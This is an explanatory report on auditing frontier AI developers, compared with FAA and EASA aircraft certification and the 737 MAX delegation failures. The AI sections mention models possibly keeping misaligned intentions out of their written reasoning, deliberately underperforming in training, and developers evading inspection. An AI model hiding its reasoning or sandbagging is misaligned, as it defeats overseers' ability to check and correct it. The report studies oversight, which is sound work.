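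AAL-3 gives auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision, along with white-box access to every model. They stay for years and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. They could still miss collusion between several parties, or tampering with the chips or monitoring tools.

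AAL-4 assumes that a company or country is trying hard to cheat. It is meant for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced visits, check logs designed to reveal any alteration, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They could find even fairly small hidden training runs, but might still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

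The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It gives its cost figures "with very high uncertainty". Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in demand for the work.

The AAL-2 date has passed, and no published assessment appears to meet the full description. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest. It lasted eleven weeks and drew on interviews and records of computing use. However, it addressed a single question, METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

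AAL-3 is very unlikely to be ready by early 2027. It requires engagements lasting several years and the right to look anywhere, but the embedded pilots at OpenAI last weeks or months, and OpenAI decides what the assessors see. The late-2027 date for AAL-4 is still a year away. In January the paper called AAL-4 infeasible, and some of the tools it would need exist only as prototypes.

### Whether the released model is the one the inspector tested

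Even a thorough audit is of little use to the public if the developer then releases a different system from the one inspected. This can happen without deception, for instance if the developer keeps training the model after the test or routes some requests to a cheaper version.

At AAL-2, *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors to develop statistical signatures of the models they examine. An inspector could, for instance, send the same prompts many times to the test version and the public service and compare the patterns in the answers. A large difference suggests that the public service runs a different model, though a new filter could also cause it. A close match is reassuring, but the developer could still have made small changes, or could be recognising the inspector's queries and sending them to the approved model.

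Cryptography could give a stronger guarantee. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes which weights it is using without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. If the inspector's test answers and the public service's answers both come with valid proofs for the same commitment, they came from the same weights.

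The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that generating the proofs behind the guarantee took about 72 times as much processor capacity as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof is much easier and takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Because generating proofs takes so much computation, a provider could prove a sample of its answers but hardly all of them.

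The team has mathematical proofs about the protocol, but it does not promise that the technical paper, the protocol and the running code all match. A proof about the weights also does not cover the filters and other software around the model, so the inspector needs to compare those separately.

### Why a finding expires

A developer can change how a system behaves without altering the model's weights, for example by relaxing a filter, connecting the model to a new tool or rewriting its standing instructions. An inspector's finding about the old configuration may therefore stop applying to the system within days.

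*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change to any of these would automatically downgrade the certification until an auditor had reviewed the change. Some findings would need checking more often than others. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year and look again after each new training run or serious incident, while software monitors the public service continuously.

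The difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Developers update their systems far more often than manufacturers in other regulated industries, and a rule that required a review after every update would give auditors more work than they could handle. According to the paper, there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

As a simple precaution, an inspector can state exactly what its finding covers. In March 2026, METR (2026) specified that its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered two drafts, dated 11 February and 3 March. It said it would publish an updated review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion.

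### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic's Summer 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 argued that there was very little risk of either model sabotaging people's work in ways that later led to catastrophe. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities.

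METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. It covered facts that an outside tester could hardly establish alone, such as whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and whether staff had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give them a chance to spot a false one. OpenAI had answered a similar checklist for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says those answers increased METR's confidence in the test results.

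One answer did prove doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them but leave them out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An inspector with access only to the finished model would have struggled to discover this.

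METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but still listed three significant issues. The number had fallen from six in an earlier draft because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's criticisms. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have misaligned habits that never appear in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely, and did not think it would create much risk in such a limited model.

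The checks on Anthropic's honesty were limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but by the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These checks can catch an honest mistake, as they did with the chain of thought, but they would probably not stop a company from deliberately misleading its reviewer.

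Anthropic removed fairly small passages from the public report, about topics such as how it filters training data and how its models differ. METR saw the full text and judged the redactions justified. METR could not publish the checklist answers. Its review also went through Anthropic's publication process under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic made no changes to it.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

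A year later METR took on the harder question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw training metrics, figures on computing use, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

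Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and stressed how uncertain this was.

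Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability and otherwise steady progress. That interpretation no longer fits once the unreleased internal models are included.

Readers cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is a serious loss for anyone trying to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

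METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But another expert could plausibly have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

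The same visit let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. But according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

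In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, and METR says it describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

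Although not false, the public statement was a confident summary of an uncertain estimate, and only someone with the private report could have noticed. The correction also came late. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's claim on 14 August, and METR published its review on 5 November. For nearly twelve weeks the public had only Anthropic's version, and by the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released newer models.

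### Who controls the evidence

These cases strongly support giving inspectors inside access. METR found a doubtful claim about training, an acceleration only partly visible in public models, and a public statement more definite than the private estimate behind it, all of which black-box testing would probably have missed.

Anthropic has also allowed criticism to appear. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions METR thought too coarse. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers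 did not change their conclusions during the publication review.

Anthropic has used this power mildly so far, but if it had vetoed that review, the public might never have known the review existed. The terms of the November assessment were better because METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers can use such a disclosure to judge how far to trust a conclusion, but they still cannot test the conclusion themselves.

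A company can also leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, found no specific redactions to comment on, but the February report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal test suites. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A promise to disclose every redaction would not cover such omissions.

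Anthropic's reasons for secrecy deserve some weight. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, which is why it wants evaluators to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Publishing a method for faster AI research could also worsen the risk METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

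On 15 October, while METR was still working on the acceleration assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Letting someone other than the developer and the inspector read the full report would help. At AAL-3, *Frontier AI Auditing* would give the unredacted version to an oversight body that could also inspect the audit. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any assessment, wants Congress to subpoena the complete version. Either arrangement would let people with no commercial stake check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors, provided that they had the expertise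 to follow the reasoning and could keep the report secret.

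## How aviation regulators inspect and approve an aircraft

In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, the manufacturing and the individual aircraft. The manufacturer does most of the testing and pays for it, but the FAA decides how much testing is enough and can insist on running its own tests. Aviation is a useful example because a manufacturer that refuses inspection cannot get this approval, while an AI developer can turn an inspector away and still release its model.

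The FAA gets its powers from an act of Congress in the U.S. Code. *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the detailed procedure. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, from a first briefing to mass production. The phases overlap, and the FAA begins reviewing the manufacturer's quality system while engineers are still designing the aircraft.

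### Agreeing on the rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a new twin-engine airliner. It briefs the FAA and applies for a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design. The application is short and consists of a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and some preliminary data. The FAA assigns a project manager, works out how many staff it needs and starts assessing the risks. For airliners and other large aircraft, the law also requires a team of specialists in subjects such as software, flight controls and human factors. Some of these specialists may come from other agencies, such as NASA.

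The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day the company applied, so the engineers have a stable target. But an application for an airliner usually lapses after five years. A company that needs longer can apply again or ask for an extension. With an extension, the aircraft must meet the rules that were in force on a date no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

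If the FAA finds its existing rules inadequate for a novel or unusual feature of an aircraft, it writes special conditions, which are extra rules meant to make that aircraft as safe as the ordinary rules would. In 2007, it wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Even so, the FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after a series of battery fires, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). A regulator can write a rule for a new technology without yet understanding every way the technology can fail.

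The FAA can also accept a design that does not strictly follow a rule if other features make up for the difference. Companies and officials often disagree about such points. FAA staff record each significant question and its answer in an issue paper. In an order to its staff, the FAA (2010) says these papers document "the negotiation and resolution of certification issues" while keeping the agency's position consistent. The company negotiates with an official who makes the final decision. The written record also makes it harder to treat one manufacturer more leniently than another.

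Next, the company drafts certification plans, which explain how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule, whether by test, calculation, inspection or simulation. One rule, for example, requires the structure to go at least three seconds without failing under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The company could apply that load to a real wing, or it could rely on calculations if earlier tests have shown that its method is reliable for that kind of structure. The FAA decides whether the proposed method is technically sound and sets the criteria for passing before the test, so neither side can easily lower the standard after a disappointing result.

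### Who tests and who decides

Under Part 21, a company applying for approval must "show" that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA must "find" that it does. The company submits the design, test reports and calculations, explains how they demonstrate compliance, and signs a statement that it has complied. The FAA examines the design and reaches its own conclusion once all the tests and inspections are complete.

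The FAA must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design that passes every specific rule but has a danger that no rule covers. If the FAA makes the required findings, the applicant has a right to the certificate, and officials cannot withhold it for an unrelated reason.

This arrangement puts most of the work on the company, which has the engineers, equipment and detailed knowledge of the design. The FAA can then concentrate on the evidence that matters most. The drawback is that the FAA starts from material the company selected and prepared. The FAA also delegates many of its findings to manufacturers' employees. In a 2017 guide, the FAA and industry groups looked forward to "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency.

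#### Checking that the test aircraft matches the design

A test on a prototype is informative only if the prototype matches the design. If the factory built the test wing with a thicker beam than the drawings show, that wing might pass while later wings, built to the drawings, would break. So before the company presents an aircraft or part for an official test, it must check the materials, parts and manufacturing process against the drawings, and sign a statement of conformity.

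FAA staff also carry out conformity inspections of the prototypes. Between the company's check and the official test, nobody may change the aircraft or part without the FAA's permission. This prevents a company from quietly fixing the prototype while leaving the fault in the design.

#### Flight tests

The company test-flies the aircraft first. For an airliner, the company's test pilot signs a report of the results and gives it to the FAA. If the aircraft is ready, the FAA issues a type inspection authorization, which allows the official flight tests to begin. The company must then conduct every flight test that the FAA considers necessary, and the FAA may conduct its own.

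Some of this flying checks compliance with specific rules, such as those on handling and performance. The rest provides reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable, and takes at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before, or at least 150 hours otherwise. The tests must stop if the company's own pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if the aircraft is found to break a rule in a way that could make further flights too dangerous or their data meaningless. They can resume only after the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

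### What happens if a manufacturer refuses

Under the eCFR's *Inspection and tests* (14 CFR 21.33), no applicant may refuse the FAA "any inspection and any flight and ground test necessary to determine compliance". The applicant cannot substitute a shorter list of tests or reschedule them for its own convenience. The FAA can require only the inspections and tests it needs to decide whether the aircraft meets the rules.

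A manufacturer that refuses the inspection cannot get a type certificate, because the FAA needs the inspection to make the findings the certificate requires. The company could still fly prototypes under an experimental certificate, but airlines could not put the aircraft into passenger service. A manufacturer that has spent billions of dollars on an airliner therefore has a strong reason to allow the inspection, even though the rule does not specify a fine for refusing.

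A company could also let inspectors in but withhold important information. Since December 2020, the law has required applicants for certification of large aircraft to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose failures that they expect could be catastrophic, and report new information that would materially change an earlier submission. Knowingly breaking these duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of an airliner programme, so the FAA's power to deny or revoke the certificate is probably the stronger deterrent.

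The U.S. Code also lets applicants, and FAA certification employees who were directly involved, appeal within the FAA when they dispute a decision about whether a design complies. An FAA engineer can therefore formally object when a manager overrules their finding against a manufacturer. The head of aviation safety must answer the appeal in writing with reasons, and senior officials must disclose any private contact with the company about it. The FAA's administrator can review the decision, but the courts cannot.

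### Approving the factory and each aircraft

The FAA issues the type certificate after a final meeting of its certification board. The certificate approves the design, but the company still needs permission to manufacture aircraft to that design.

To get a production certificate, the company must have a quality system that controls its drawings, suppliers, manufacturing processes and tests. It must also have a procedure for dealing with faulty parts that have already left the factory. The FAA audits the system and may inspect the premises, technical data and finished products. It may also inspect suppliers, so a manufacturer cannot avoid scrutiny by buying a part from another company.

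Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues when the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A manufacturer with a production certificate normally does not have to prove this for every aircraft, but the FAA can still inspect any of them. A manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft that does not match the design risks a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft.

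| Certificate | What it approves | Who applies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The design | Usually the manufacturer, though anyone interested may apply | Until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it |
| Production | The manufacture of copies | The holder of the type certificate, or a company with a licence to use it | As above |
| Airworthiness | One aircraft | The aircraft's registered owner | Usually while the aircraft stays on the US register and the owner maintains it under FAA rules |

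Manufacturers keep changing a design for decades. Under Part 21, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on things such as weight, strength or reliability, and major otherwise. If the FAA finds a change so extensive that it needs to investigate the whole aircraft again, the company must apply for a new type certificate.

For smaller changes, the company can apply to amend the existing approval. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires the changed parts and the areas they affect to meet the rules in force when the company applies, but exceptions can let a new version of an old aircraft meet some older rules instead. This saves repeating work on parts that have flown safely for years, but it gives manufacturers a reason to present a new aircraft as a modest revision.

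### The FAA's powers after approval

The FAA keeps its access after it approves an aircraft. Manufacturers must report certain failures, including fires caused by a faulty system and engine failures, within 24 hours of determining that they happened. Federal law also lets the FAA reinspect an aircraft, an engine or the holder of a production certificate "at any time", without waiting for an accident or showing that it suspects a problem.

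If the FAA finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the fault, for instance by replacing a part or inspecting it more often. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft in breach of the directive. The aircraft can often stay in service until a deadline for the work, but if the fault is serious enough, the directive can require the repair before the next flight.

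The FAA can also amend, suspend or revoke a certificate when safety and the public interest require it. It must normally give the holder its reasons and a chance to answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that also investigates accidents. An appeal usually puts the order on hold, which protects the holder from a mistaken decision but could leave a dangerous aircraft flying.

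In an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB must decide within five days of the request. It must settle the whole appeal within 60 days. After that, the holder can go to court, and in some cases so can the FAA.

Regulators can ground an aircraft even faster. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA used its emergency powers to stop US airlines from flying the aircraft and to stop all flights of it in US territory. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately. Aircraft already in the air could continue to the nearest planned landing but could not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had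 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX while investigators were still looking for a shared cause of the two crashes, because new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data showed similarities between the flights. The review of the automated flight control system took 20 months, and on 18 November 2020 the FAA signed the order allowing the aircraft to return to service. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022), an airworthiness directive then replaced the ban for the existing US fleet. The directive required repairs before any aircraft flew again, and airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance.

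### Who pays for the inspection

Congress sets the FAA's budget each year, and much of the money comes from a trust fund funded by taxes on airline tickets, aviation fuel and other parts of air travel. A US manufacturer pays for its own engineers and tests, but the FAA does not ordinarily charge it a fee for examining a design in the United States. A company that dislikes a finding therefore cannot punish the FAA by taking its business elsewhere, though it can still complain to Congress, which sets the budget. The budget does not rise automatically with the number of applications, so a busy period can leave the FAA short of staff.

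The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, gets part of its income from fees paid by the companies it examines. According to EASA's *Fees & Charges — FAQ*, the European Commission, not EASA, sets these fees by regulation. Most are flat fees, and EASA bills other work by the hour.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets the current rates, which have applied since 1 January 2026. The fee for a type certificate application is €2,885,540 for the first 12 months if the aircraft weighs more than 150 tonnes. It is €2,377,030 for aircraft of 55 to 150 tonnes, a class that includes the most common single-aisle airliners, and €7,440 for the smallest aeroplanes. After the first year, the company pays 1/365 of the annual fee per day, or about €7,900 for the heaviest class. Fees for a five-year project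 in that class would therefore total about €14.4 million before inflation adjustments and travel expenses.

When an inspector negotiates its fee with the company it inspects, the company can pressure it by asking for a narrower inspection at a lower price or hinting that it will hire someone more agreeable next time. EASA's applicants have much less room to do this, because the rates are public and a company that wants EU approval for an airliner cannot apply to another agency instead.

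EASA normally collects the fee before doing the work, and the company owes money for the work done even if EASA rejects the design, so EASA does not lose its pay by refusing. If a project needs more staff than usual, EASA can raise the fee to cover the extra cost, so it need not inspect a difficult design less thoroughly. If a company does not pay, EASA can reject its application, or suspend or revoke a certificate it already holds.

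Fixed fees do not remove all of the industry's influence, because EASA as a whole still needs income from manufacturers and airlines. ERA, a European airline association, reports in *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026* that the latest revision of the fees followed a review that recommended making revenue cover all costs. The European Commission also wants the fees to avoid harming the competitiveness of European industry, and provides for consultation with interested parties before they change. Companies can therefore lobby for lower fees. But their competitors would pay less too, so lobbying is a poor way to get a favourable finding on one aircraft.

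A daily charge could in theory tempt EASA to work slowly. The regulation reduces this temptation because the fees are meant to recover costs without building up a large surplus. EASA must also keep the fees in a separate account and send an annual breakdown of its costs to the Commission, its own management board and an industry advisory body.

### How regulators use each other's approvals

Airliners are sold in many countries, and repeating the full approval process in each would take years and tie up scarce engineers, so regulators rely on each other's work. Part 21 lets the FAA issue a type certificate for a foreign aircraft if the United States has an agreement with the country responsible for the design. That country's authority must certify that it has examined and tested the aircraft and found that it meets either US requirements or the country's own requirements plus whatever the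 FAA adds to reach an equivalent level of safety. The applicant must also supply technical data.

EASA has a similar process, called validation, and usually charges different fees for it because the foreign authority has already done part of the work. The second regulator still makes its own decision, but it can concentrate on points where its rules differ or the design is unusual. This provides a useful outside check on the work of the manufacturer's home regulator. But if the home regulator has missed a problem in something that looked routine, the second may miss it too.

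Americans rely heavily on foreign approvals. Airways Magazine's *Visualized* reports that 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft fly in the United States, including 2,678 Bombardier jets. This dependence can be exploited in a trade dispute. ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* reports that President Trump announced he was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada, although he had no direct legal mandate to do so.

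After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Trump claimed that Canada had refused for ten years to certify jets made by the American company Gulfstream in order to protect a Canadian competitor. The Canadian Press (2026) judged the claim misleading in *Fact check*. Ryan (2026), in *Trump Threatens Bombardier Sales Ban*, reported that Trump also threatened in September to bar Bombardier from the American market unless it built its aircraft in the United States.

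The law gives certificate holders some protection against this. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can revoke an aircraft's certificate on safety grounds or for breaking noise rules, but not over a trade dispute. The holder could appeal to the NTSB and then to a court. A president may have other ways to restrict imports, but using safety certification for that purpose would make it harder for regulators to trust each other's approvals.

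A regulator that relies on another country's approval can still ground the aircraft. In March 2019, regulators in dozens of countries and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA was still defending its safety, as Axios reported. The FAA, which had approved the design, then grounded it too.

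## Delegated inspection and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, did much of the inspection behind the agency's 2017 approval of the 737 MAX. Congress allows this delegation, the FAA has used it for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries delegate too. After two MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, several inquiries examined how much delegation had contributed, and Congress rewrote some of the rules.

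### From individual designees to company units

Under the older system, the FAA appoints individual engineers, known as designees, to carry out examinations and tests for it. Some are independent consultants and others work for the manufacturer. An FAA contact oversees each designee's work.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a company to form a unit of people who make findings for the agency. The law calls them unit members, though Boeing called them authorized representatives while it was developing the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing chose its roughly 1,500 unit members with little FAA involvement, paid them and supervised them. It also reports that Boeing managers and advisers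 stood between the members and the FAA's engineers, partly to spare the engineers a large number of questions.

One engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer said that this check no longer existed.

The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. This figure counts activities, so it does not measure the importance of the remaining 6%.

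The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, according to the international review of the MAX. Of these, 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers, so there was one engineer for about every 62 unit members. The engineers also had their own certification work. The FAA could remove a designee who performed badly, but it seldom did, and the process was slow. In one case, it began to worry about a designee in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001.

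### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The update needed larger engines, and the 737 sits so low that Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack). In one steep test turn, the control column did not resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as FAA rules require.

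Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. The original version activated only in extreme, fast manoeuvres, when it detected both a high angle of attack and a strong g-force. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees.

In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four unit members knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said that no rule required it to share the documents.

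### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators by name, sometimes as new. But in 2013 a group of employees discussed how to present the system. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name internally and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabilizer. A member of the unit, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

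Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA had required that training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft, or at least $200 million on the airline's firm orders.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents covering MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too.

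### The redesign of March 2016

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger MCAS. It could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before, and no longer needed a strong g-force to activate. It could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Without the g-force condition, a single faulty sensor could activate it in ordinary flight. A unit member had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign later told the committee's staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second test. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what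 would happen if parts of the system failed.

Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed. They did not know about the redesign, and neither did the office that oversaw Boeing. FAA test pilots knew because the redesign affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices.

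In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a unit member raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues reviewed the matter, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA about the concerns, and it approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before and survived because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what to switch off. On 10 March 2019 a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. A new aircraft should not depend on a crew quickly diagnosing a system that its manual leaves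 out, though critics also blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots.

### What the inquiries found

The FAA commissioned an international panel that included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gave a fairly technical account of the FAA's mistakes. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposed certification work properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on unit members.

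The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal issue paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger. But the engineers could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents how the system was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

The House committee's inquiry lasted 18 months and drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsher than the others. They accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it regulated. The staff looked only at Boeing's ODA, so their findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

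The committee obtained a survey that Boeing did of its unit members in 2016. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

A survey of the FAA's safety staff raised similar concerns. In the aircraft certification service, 54% of respondents said the FAA did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. However, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

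In February 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that its limitations had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). AVweb reported that one weakness was the FAA's guidance, which did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The inspector general also doubted whether the FAA could yet spot the next serious problem at Boeing's ODA.

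### Which failures came from delegation

Delegation caused some of the harm. Unit members knew about the 10-second test and the repeated activation, and the FAA would have wanted to know about both. But they worked for Boeing, reported through Boeing's managers and had no duty to tell the FAA. Lack of skill was not the main problem, because some of them raised the right questions, but they raised them with colleagues who were trying to finish the aircraft. Delegating the safety documents also took away one of the FAA's best chances to study MCAS directly.

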